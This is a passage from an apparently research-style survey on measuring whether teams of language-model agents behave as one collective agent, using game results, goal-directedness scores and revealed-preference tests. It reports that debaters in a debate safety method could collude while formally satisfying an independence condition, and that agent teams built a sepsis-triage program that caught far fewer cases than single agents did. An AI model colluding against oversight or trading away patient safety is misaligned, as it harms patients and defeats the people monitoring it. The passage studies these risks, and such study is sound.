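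*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models in single-round games against copies of themselves. The copies did not communicate, but each knew that the others ran on the same model. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff of the worst equilibrium in which the players use the same strategy. Across seven kinds of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

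The open-weight models did best where the copies gained by matching. Several scored below −0.5 where the copies needed to choose differently. The theory suggests this pattern, since identical reasoning helps two copies match but gives them no way to divide up roles.

When two teams of two or three agents played games with three actions, nearly every model did worse than the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether those models would have kept their advantage. The prompts also told each copy to maximise its own reward, so the scores measure how well copies coordinate and don't directly test whether they act as one agent.

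### When no collective agent can emerge

For safety, it would be useful to rule out a collective agent without testing every possible goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one such result (Proposition 16). If the members' policies are independent, meaning that each member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms, then under two further assumptions the group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

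The first assumption is that the simple model is a strong abstraction. The second is that the value mapping keeps the collective agent's inputs distinct, so situations that the members would see as different stay different in the simple model.

The proof shows that the collective agent cannot behave differently on the same inputs in two contexts, as a non-trivial agent must. Because the abstraction is strong, the tester can produce both contexts by changing the detailed model. The members keep their policies through both changes, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The inputs correspond one to one, and the equation carries this result over to the simple model, so the collective agent also responds in the same way in both contexts.

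A warehouse example shows why the inputs have to stay distinct. Suppose the team always fills the glove order first when a box costs $12 and the tape order first when it costs $20, but the simple model records both prices as "expensive". At the "expensive" price, the team would usually put gloves first in a season when most prices are $12 and tape first in a season when most are $20. Its policy would seem to have changed, but only because the simple model doesn't distinguish the two prices.

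Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help show that the participants in a safety method such as debate are not jointly pursuing some other goal. The condition on members is very hard for language models to meet. A debater reads what its opponent writes and adjusts to it, and it would adjust to news about how the judge awards points. One could formally satisfy the condition by identifying each member's policy with its frozen weights, which do not change during a debate. But the adaptation would then appear in the ordinary variables instead of the mechanism variables, and the debaters could still collude. The proposition also does not cover groups in which even one member's policy responds to something.

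### Countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also use their framework to measure how close a group comes to being one agent. They simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and are harmed by the world total. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

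The interventions lower the coefficient a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. The detailed model computes an equilibrium among all citizens under the voting system. The simple model has five agents, one for each country. Each agent's utility function has the same form as a citizen's but its own coefficients, A, B and D. In equilibrium each country's pollution is A/2B − (D/B)Q, so only the ratios A/B and D/B matter.

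The intervention mapping has to turn 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences into five changes in countries' preferences. The researchers assume that the interventions affect only A/B. They estimate each country's D/B from how its pollution responds to the world total under ten interventions that don't change its citizens' preferences. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's A/B, and test it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicts the pollution that occurs without any intervention.

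| Voting system | How a country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty pay, and the system picks the level with the greatest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

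The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

The VCG result mostly checks the method. The sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so each country is guaranteed to behave exactly as one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from the neural network. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its error of 0.142, about 89% below the baseline, is more informative. It shows that a group can behave very much like one agent even when its decision rule does not add up its members' interests.

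The random dictator result is harder to interpret. The model's error is 9.3% higher than the baseline's, and it does slightly worse in all five countries. But the baseline's error is nearly four times what it is under the other systems. This is probably because pollution depends heavily on which citizen is drawn to decide, and neither the baseline nor the neural network has that information.

In any single draw, each country acts exactly as its dictator would, so it is one agent with the dictator's utility function, but no single utility function describes the country over many draws. A simple model with fixed goals can't satisfy the equation exactly, because it predicts one level of pollution where the detailed model produces a range. A simple model in which each country's goal was itself random might satisfy it, but the researchers did not try one. Their score also compares a single prediction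 with a single draw, while the definition compares probability distributions.

Learning also seems to have gone badly. For this system the researchers used the average of the citizens' own D/B ratios, because the draw would have biased an estimate from the simulated votes. The network could in principle have learned to ignore its inputs and predict a constant, so its failure to match a constant baseline suggests a problem with training, perhaps that it fitted the noise in 1,000 random draws. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning a mapping. The result therefore counts against modelling each country as an agent with one fixed goal of this form, but it does not show that no collective agent exists.

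For all three systems, the simulation's baseline ignores the interventions, so any reasonable predictor should beat it. A neural network trained to predict pollution directly, with no agents in the model, might have done as well as the collective agents. The test interventions also came from the same distribution as the training ones. Treating a country as an agent should help most with new kinds of change, such as another country adopting a strict limit, but the simulation doesn't include any.

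### Running the test on a team of language models

No published study appears to have run this test on a team of language models. Jørgensen and colleagues leave it to future work and suggest starting with simpler reinforcement learning systems. For complex systems, they propose treating a few whole policies as the options in a small game and testing for a collective agent in that game. They also warn that their models describe members that have reached an equilibrium, and some learning systems cycle without reaching one.

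Before running such an experiment in the warehouse, the manager writes down the simple model, a single agent that loses w points for each missing box of gloves and 1 point for each missing roll of tape. If tape costs $5 a roll, this agent should fill the glove order first whenever a box costs less than 5w dollars. Its priority should switch at a glove price of $10 if w is 2, $15 if w is 3 and $20 if w is 4.

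The manager then sends all three members a memo with the new penalty rule. The simplest intervention mapping sets w to 4 when the memo states a weight of 4. But the members might read the memo differently, so the manager could fit the mapping on data from some weeks, as the researchers did with the voting countries, and then keep it fixed.

The team has to redo the whole week, from forecast to approval, under each new rule, because changing one action changes the history behind every later decision, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains for games between language models. An experimenter who edits one output and keeps the rest fixed may miss the effect on the system. The manager should also run each setting several times and compare the whole spread of orders with the prediction.

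The most useful test settings are those where the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the manager fits the mapping with weights of 2 and 3 and keeps a weight of 4 for the final test, with gloves at $18, the usual budget of $1,000 and the usual forecast of 60 boxes and 80 rolls. The single-agent model predicts that the team will buy gloves first and order 55 boxes and 2 rolls. A team that has only learned to buy tape first whenever gloves cost more than $15 would order 80 rolls and 33 boxes. The manager should also compare the single-agent model's errors with those of a model that has three separate agents and a model that has no agents. The voting simulation did not make these comparisons.

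*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler game in which two agents each choose whether to query, at a private cost, or to work locally. With a cost of 0.10, each agent gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. Both querying and both working locally are equilibria, as in the shared-payoff example, but querying is worthwhile only for an agent that is more than 90% sure its partner will query too.

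Raising the query cost would distinguish the explanations. Above 0.15, each agent does better by working locally whatever its partner does, but below 0.30 the two still earn more when both query. Two agents that each choose the best response for their own payoff should therefore stop querying at 0.15 or earlier. A single agent maximising the total should stop at 0.30. Copies that assumed they would think alike would also stop at 0.30, and under the behavioural definition that would be a form of collective agency, not a false alarm.

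The closest recent experiment compares teams with single agents but does not test for abstraction. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to one language-model agent and to a team of nine copies with a shared goal, one as project manager and eight as coders. One task was to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agent or team had to choose between safety and cost.

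Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams chose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, as members tended to keep to their assigned part of the work and were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. Giving one member authority over safety, together with a written safety specification, brought the teams back to the range of the single agents.

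These results show that a team built from one model can make different trade-offs from that model working alone, even when every member has the same goal. The team could still be a collective agent, because a model of a single agent that cared more about cost and less about missed cases might predict its choices very well. To test this, the researchers would have to vary the cost of treatment or the required share of cases and see whether the team's choices shifted as that agent's would. They mostly varied the team's instructions and structure, and kept both targets fixed.

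## Scoring how well one goal predicts the group

The abstraction test checks whether an equation holds exactly, and few real teams would satisfy it. In the voting simulation, the researchers had to use an average error instead. Goal-directedness scores allow for imperfect agents. They measure how much better a tester can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by using a simpler method, such as guessing at random.

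### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its main example is another mouse. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse sees which, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

The tester starts with a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. That is not yet enough for a prediction, because a skilled mouse and a clumsy one can want the same thing. So for every average utility that a mouse could reach, the tester takes the most random policy that reaches it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its rate of success. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

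P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / (sum of exp(β × U(d′, s)) over all options d′)

where s is what the mouse observes, d is its choice, and U(d, s) is the utility it can expect from that choice. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better option almost every time.

The score compares the best of these policies with random guessing:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/n)]

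where n is the number of options and the average runs over what the mouse really does. The best fit for this mouse is β = log 2, which predicts that it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69. These are natural logarithms. In bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. When an agent makes several decisions, the tester works backwards from the last one to find the value of each action and adds up the scores.

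This version assumes that the tester knows the goal. If they don't, they name a family of utility functions, or just the variables that the goal might concern, and take the highest score that any function in the family achieves. If the mouse's goal can only concern whether it gets the cheese, the family effectively has three members: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

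The paper proves four properties of the score:

- Multiplying a utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. An earlier method lacks this property and would rate a mouse as more goal-directed if the tester wrote the utilities as ±2 instead of ±1.
- A policy that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the only best action gets the maximum, which grows with the number of decisions and options.
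- A system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect.
- If decisions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, the unknown-goal score for the nearer outcome is at least as high. If the warehouse's orders affect profit only through the stock on its shelves, a team that pursues profit will seem to pursue stock at least as strongly. The manager then doesn't have to wait for the annual accounts, but also can't tell whether the team wants stock for its own sake.

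Because the constant in the first property may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the same score for the goal of finding cheese as one that always finds it. The paper suggests changing the sign of the score when a policy does worse than random, though it keeps the unsigned version for simplicity.

MEG automatically handles half of the triviality problem, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number predicts random choice and so scores zero. The tester has to guard against the other half, a function written after the fact to reward exactly what the system did. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. MEG lets the tester restrict the goal to other variables, such as the state of the shelves, but this helps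 less when outcomes follow closely from actions. Glove stock tracks glove orders, so a sufficiently elaborate function of the stock could still encode the whole year's orders, and the manager would still have to test the goal on new weeks. Restricting the variables also means that a team pursuing something the manager did not think to measure will get a misleadingly low score.

### What the small experiments found

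The paper tests the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it one square toward the cliff. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the researchers made a good policy act at random some of the time. As the rate of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the known-goal score fell from 2.4 to about 0.01 and the unknown-goal score fell from 26 to 0.09. The known-goal score was surprisingly low even at 10%, given that an optimal policy scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG assumes that a competent agent rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this policy was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that pursues a goal can therefore look almost aimless if its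 mistakes differ from the kind the model assumes.

In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The optimal policy's known-goal score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because many policies do well at it. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

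With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score was 34.3, lower than the known-goal score. A family that includes the true goal should never score lower than the true goal alone, but the researchers searched the family by training a neural network, which can miss the best function. The method therefore gives only a lower bound. It also requires running different policies in the environment, and it may need too much computation for large problems.

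### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If the warehouse team simply follows the rule "if over budget, cut tape", that rule will predict its orders much better than guessing, without mentioning a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal with a mechanical explanation. It calls a system a device if it is best described as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is best described as pursuing a goal with occasional mistakes.

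The tester draws up a family of devices and a family of agents, gives each family a prior probability of one half, and calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

"Heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

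Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. The table gives each family's misfit, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the moves, so a lower value means a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent |
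|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1. The fourth row also assumes that the agents could occasionally change goals. Without this assumption, their misfit was 92.1 and the device would have fit better.

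The method can only choose between the explanations on its lists. It gave the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, though neither family described the triangle well. It also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. This seems right, but the list of goals contained only balloons, so the method could not have identified avoiding walls as a goal.

In the warehouse, a week helps distinguish the written rule to cut tape from the goal of minimising the penalty only if the two predict different actions. Suppose that when they differ, each gives a 10% chance to the action the other predicts. As long as gloves cost less than $15 a box, the predictions are the same, and even a hundred such weeks would not change the odds. If gloves cost $20 and the team buys tape first, one week moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of the goal, and three such weeks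 move them to 729 to 1.

### Separating the will from the ability

A low score may only mean that a system is bad at its task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), the researchers try to remove this confusion by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has toward a goal it has received. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

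If random towers average 15 cm and a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, the model scores 0.5 for building a 16 cm tower. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if the result is poor. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

The hard part is estimating the best result the model's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues did this in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors there and simulated a builder that made the same errors and then stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used that builder's average tower height as their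 estimate of the best result.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones as it built the towers, and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when building was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan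 the towers.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

The score assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks and understands how they fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always understood. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly might take fewer measurements because it was pursuing that goal instead. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results may be weak evidence about current models.

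Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. The model did worse in grids that were larger or had more walls. When the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly.

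Some of the grids also contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. A tester who saw only these last runs might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

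Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can use such a map to check whether a bad move came from a wrong belief or a different aim. An agent team has no single network to probe, so the same approach could at most show what each member represents.

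### Treating the team's actions as one decision

None of this work scores teams. The rest of this part extends MEG to them and is not a published method.

Suppose two members each choose A or B in every round. Each picks A half the time, but their choices match in 90% of rounds. A model that gives each member its own preference for A or B predicts that member's choices no better than chance. A model in which one member wants to match the other does no better if that member can't see the other's choice. The other member is equally likely to pick A or B, so both options are equally good to the first, and the model predicts 50% for each.

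MEG already allows for several decisions, but it predicts each one from the information available when the agent makes it. If neither member sees the other's choice, the two predictions are independent and cannot capture the matching. The tester therefore merges the two choices into one decision with four options: AA, BB, AB and BA. A goal of matching, at the right level of competence, gives AA and BB a probability of 0.45 each and AB and BA a probability of 0.05 each. The average log probability is

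0.9 × log₂ 0.45 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.05 = −1.47 bits

Random guessing among four options scores −2 bits a round, so predicting from the goal of matching gains 0.53 bits a round. The gain would reach its maximum of 1 bit if the pair always matched.

A pair's score needs to be compared with its members' separate scores as well as with random guessing. Suppose each member independently picks A 90% of the time. They match in 82% of rounds, so a goal of matching scores 0.32 bits even though neither member responds to the other. But a preference for A scores 0.53 bits for each member, or 1.06 bits for the two together, so it explains their choices better than the matching goal does. In the original example, the members' separate scores are zero, so the whole 0.53 bits comes from the relation between their choices.

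The other precaution is to allow for chance. Over 20 rounds, a pair choosing at random would still gain about 0.04 bits on average from the best-fitting degree of matching or mismatching. If the tester could pick any utility function over the four options, the average would be about 0.11 bits. Both figures shrink with more rounds, and scoring the goal on rounds not used to fit it removes this advantage.

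### Why the pair's score is not enough

Something must connect the two members for them to match in 90% of rounds, but the score does not identify what it is. Suppose both run on the same language model and see the same code word in each round, and the model tends to pick A for some words and B for others. If each member follows this tendency about 95% of the time and departs from it independently of the other, they will match in 90% of rounds. The pair again scores 0.53 bits, although neither member is trying to match the other.

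To tell the goal from the habit, the tester can give the pair a point for matching in the first half of the rounds and a point for choosing differently in the second half. Both members know the current rule. A pair that pursues points as well as before will choose differently in 90% of the second-half rounds, while a pair with a shared habit will keep matching.

If the tester scores the second half separately, the pair with the habit still gets 0.53 bits, because MEG scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. Scoring both halves together, with "earn points" as the goal, fixes this. The pair with the habit earns points in 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 50% overall, which is no better than chance, so its score falls to zero. The pair that follows the points still scores 0.53 bits.

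Choosing differently is also harder than matching. Identical copies that cannot communicate and have nothing to tell them apart can do no better than toss coins, so they differ half the time. Copies that switched from 90% matching to coin tosses would have responded to the new rule as well as they could, but they would earn points in only 70% of all rounds and score about 0.12 bits. One remedy, suggested by the approach of Everitt and colleagues, is to first measure how often the pair can differ when explicitly asked to. Giving the members numbers or letting them exchange a message would also help.

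Even a pair that passes may be two separate agents, since each member has its own reason to adapt if it receives the points itself. To tell these apart, the tester needs a payoff under which two self-interested members would behave differently from a single agent. In the query game, the two predictions differ for costs between 0.15 and 0.30.

Larger teams are harder to score. Ten members with four options each have 1,048,576 joint actions, and no tester will see more than a small fraction of them. The warehouse is easier because its three members produce one order, which the manager can score against the resulting shortages.

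### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each of these scores requires the tester to choose which variables the goal may concern, which devices to compare it with, or which actions to merge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that such choices are unavoidable, because any judgment about a system's agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, which variables the observer uses to decide where its actions originate, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, a person with a stick may be one system or two, depending on what they are doing. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could count as having 20 degrees as its goal. On this view, maximum entropy is another principle that the observer chooses.

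Where to draw the boundary of an agent team is in dispute, but a tester can measure how well each choice predicts behavior. In the example, a frame that draws one boundary around both members predicts their choices 0.53 bits a round better than a frame that keeps them apart. The gain would disappear if the tester drew the boundary around one member and an unrelated agent from another experiment. The paper suggests that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing frames, although it leaves the formal work for later. By this measure, some frames are better than others, but the choice still depends on the observer, because two testers who want to predict different things, such as the warehouse's orders and the wording of its messages, might reasonably draw different boundaries.

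Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score describes only how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it. One of their objections to MEG concerns a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching, and MEG gives every such mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems to me a reason to read the score as a measure of evidence, as its inventors recommend, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse is searching for it.

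Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection, which applies more directly to teams. They imagine two mice that respond to each other's choices. To predict one mouse, the tester has to model its beliefs about the other, which include beliefs about the first, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Treating their choices as one decision avoids this regress, because the tester predicts only what the mice do together. But the score then doesn't show how they arrive at their joint action, and it is useful only if the merged model predicts well.

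Rajcic and Søgaard's most persistent objection is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. Similarly, the warehouse team might want to keep gloves in stock, or to keep all protective equipment in stock. While gloves are the only protective equipment it orders, both goals predict the same orders and earn the same score. If the manager starts selling masks as well, the two goals will predict different orders the first time the budget runs short. Many researchers would reply that such scores are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where they are appropriate.

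## Revealed-preference tests on the group's choices

Unlike the goal-directedness scores, revealed-preference tests from economics don't require the tester to start with a goal or a family of goals. The tester records what a buyer chose at different prices and checks whether any sensible utility function could explain all the choices together. If none could, the buyer is not pursuing one fixed goal of that kind. When the buyer is a team, failing the test counts against modelling the team as a single agent.

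A "sensible" utility function can't be constant, because a constant one can explain any choices. Economists rule it out by assuming that, whatever a buyer orders, it would prefer some slightly different order. Such a buyer always has a use for spare money, so passing up a cheaper order reveals something about what it wants.

### From choices to preferences

Suppose the warehouse team buys order A in a week when it could have afforded order B. The choice reveals that the team likes A at least as much as B. If its choice in another week reveals that it likes B at least as much as C, the two choices together reveal that it likes A at least as much as C. Chains like this can be any length.

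Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if the team's choices reveal a preference for A over B, then A must have cost at least as much as B in the week the team bought B. Otherwise the team could have bought A, which it likes at least as well, and had money left for something extra.

As Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes every choice the best one the buyer could afford. Well-behaved means continuous, higher for larger orders, and concave, so that extra units don't become more valuable as they pile up. If choices pass GARP, then no further test of the same data can show that they are irrational in this sense.

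Now suppose the team has $10 a week and makes these two orders:

| Week | Glove price | Tape price | Order | Cost | What the other week's order would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 5 rolls of tape | $10 | $5 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 boxes of gloves | $10 | $5 |

In week 1 the team could have bought the five boxes of gloves and had $5 left, but it bought five rolls of tape, so it must strictly prefer the tape. In week 2 it could have bought the five rolls and had $5 left, but it bought the gloves. No utility function that increases with order size can fit both choices, so the team fails GARP.

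Afriat's theorem also gives a numerical version of the check. The tester looks for a utility level u for each order and a positive number λ for each week, which represents the value of an extra dollar that week. For any two weeks s and t, these have to satisfy

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of order s at week t's prices − cost of order t at week t's prices)

For the warehouse, this requires u(2) − u(1) ≤ −5λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −5λ(2). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −5(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible if both λs are positive. A computer can quickly run the same check on a long record of orders. If the check succeeds, the u and λ values it finds can be used to construct a utility function that fits the data, though usually many others would fit too.

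### The size of a failure and the power of the test

Real buyers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how badly the choices fail the test. The most common measure, also by Afriat, is the critical cost efficiency index. The tester shrinks each week's budget to a fraction e of what the buyer spent and counts only the alternatives the buyer could have afforded on the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

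In the warehouse, the alternative costs $5 in both weeks. At any e above 0.5, the reduced budget is more than $5, and the contradiction remains. At 0.5 the budget is exactly $5 and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0.95 would mean that some utility function ranks each chosen order above everything that was more than 5% cheaper.

Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. This can happen when an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen order, because any shrinking of the budget removes that alternative from the comparison. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the buyer spends the whole budget. Other measures calculate how much money a trader could extract from the buyer's contradictory choices, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

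A more serious problem is that nearly anyone can pass a weak test. Suppose the warehouse team picked each of its two weekly orders at random from all those costing exactly $10. It would contradict itself only if the first order contained more than 3⅓ rolls of tape and the second more than 3⅓ boxes of gloves. Each of these has a one-in-three chance, so the team would pass eight times out of nine. If prices stayed the same and only the budget changed, the team could never fail.

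More budgets with different prices make the test much stronger. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budgets with random prices, and 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. This simulation is the null model for a GARP test, and a tester who reports a pass should also report the simulation's result.

### Two consistent members, one inconsistent team

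The contradictory orders could come from a team whose members are perfectly consistent. Suppose the buyer only wants tape and the approver only wants gloves, and they take turns deciding. In week 1 the buyer spends the whole $10 on tape at $2 a roll and gets five rolls. In week 2 the approver spends it all on gloves at $2 a box and gets five boxes. These are exactly the orders in the table. (Committees that vote can also contradict themselves when none of their members do.)

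The result depends on whose turn comes first. If the approver had decided in week 1, it would have bought ten boxes of gloves at $1 each, and the buyer would have bought ten rolls of tape at $1 each in week 2. Neither order would have been affordable in the other week, so the team would have passed with an index of 1. If a coin toss chose who decided each week, the team would fail one time in four. Over many weeks of varied prices, contradictions would become very likely.

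A team with conflicting aims can also pass every time. Suppose the buyer always gets half the budget and spends it on tape, the approver spends the other half on gloves, and the two never exchange a message. They order 5 boxes of gloves and 2½ rolls of tape at the first week's prices, and 2½ boxes and 5 rolls at the second week's. A single agent whose utility is the logarithm of gloves plus the logarithm of tape would make the same choices at any prices. The single-agent model therefore predicts this team's orders correctly when prices change, but it would fail if the manager changed how the budget was divided.

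Passing a revealed-preference test shows that one goal could explain the team's orders at the tested prices, but it doesn't show how the members produce them, since a team following a written rule to buy gloves first would also pass.

### Couples and single people

Economists have faced the same problem with households for decades. The traditional unitary model treats a household as one decision-maker with one utility function. If the model is right, household spending should meet the same conditions as a single person's.

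Anyone who maximises a single utility function satisfies a condition economists call symmetry. Suppose the price of tape rises by a dollar and the budget rises just enough to make up for the lost buying power. The resulting change in purchases of gloves must equal the change in purchases of tape after the same price rise and budget adjustment for gloves. Another condition, income pooling, is that only a household's total income should affect its spending, whichever member earned it.

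Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested these conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for one-person households, and they also rejected income pooling for two-person households. Single people serve as a control, because they would probably have failed the symmetry test too if the spending equations were simply wrong. In the 1994 version of the paper, the estimates for couples that assumed a single utility function also had problems that the estimates for single people did not.

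The alternative they tested lies between one shared goal and no coordination at all. In the collective model, each member has a utility function of its own, and the members bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Efficient here means Pareto efficient: with the money available, nobody could be better off without making somebody else worse off. For two members, the household acts as if it maximised

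U₁ + μ × U₂

where μ represents the second member's bargaining power. If μ never changed, this sum would be a single utility function and the household would pass as one agent. But μ can change with prices or with each member's income, and then no single function explains all the choices. The random-dictator country in the voting simulation had a similar problem, since its goal changed with each draw.

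The collective model allows couples to violate symmetry, but only through bargaining power. Browning and Chiappori found that the couples' spending did not violate the model's restrictions. This supports the model less than it may seem to, because its restrictions are looser than symmetry and therefore harder to violate.

In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) assumed that couples were efficient and asked what determined each partner's share. Among Canadian couples without children, spending on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on the couple's lifetime wealth.

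### Testing for efficient bargaining from choices alone

These studies assumed particular mathematical forms for how people spend. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, dropped that assumption and developed a GARP-style test of the collective model that uses only prices and the household's total purchases. Because the tester doesn't know who consumed what, the test checks whether any division of the goods between the members could make each of them consistent. It assumes that if the household chose A when it could have afforded B, at least one member must prefer A to B.

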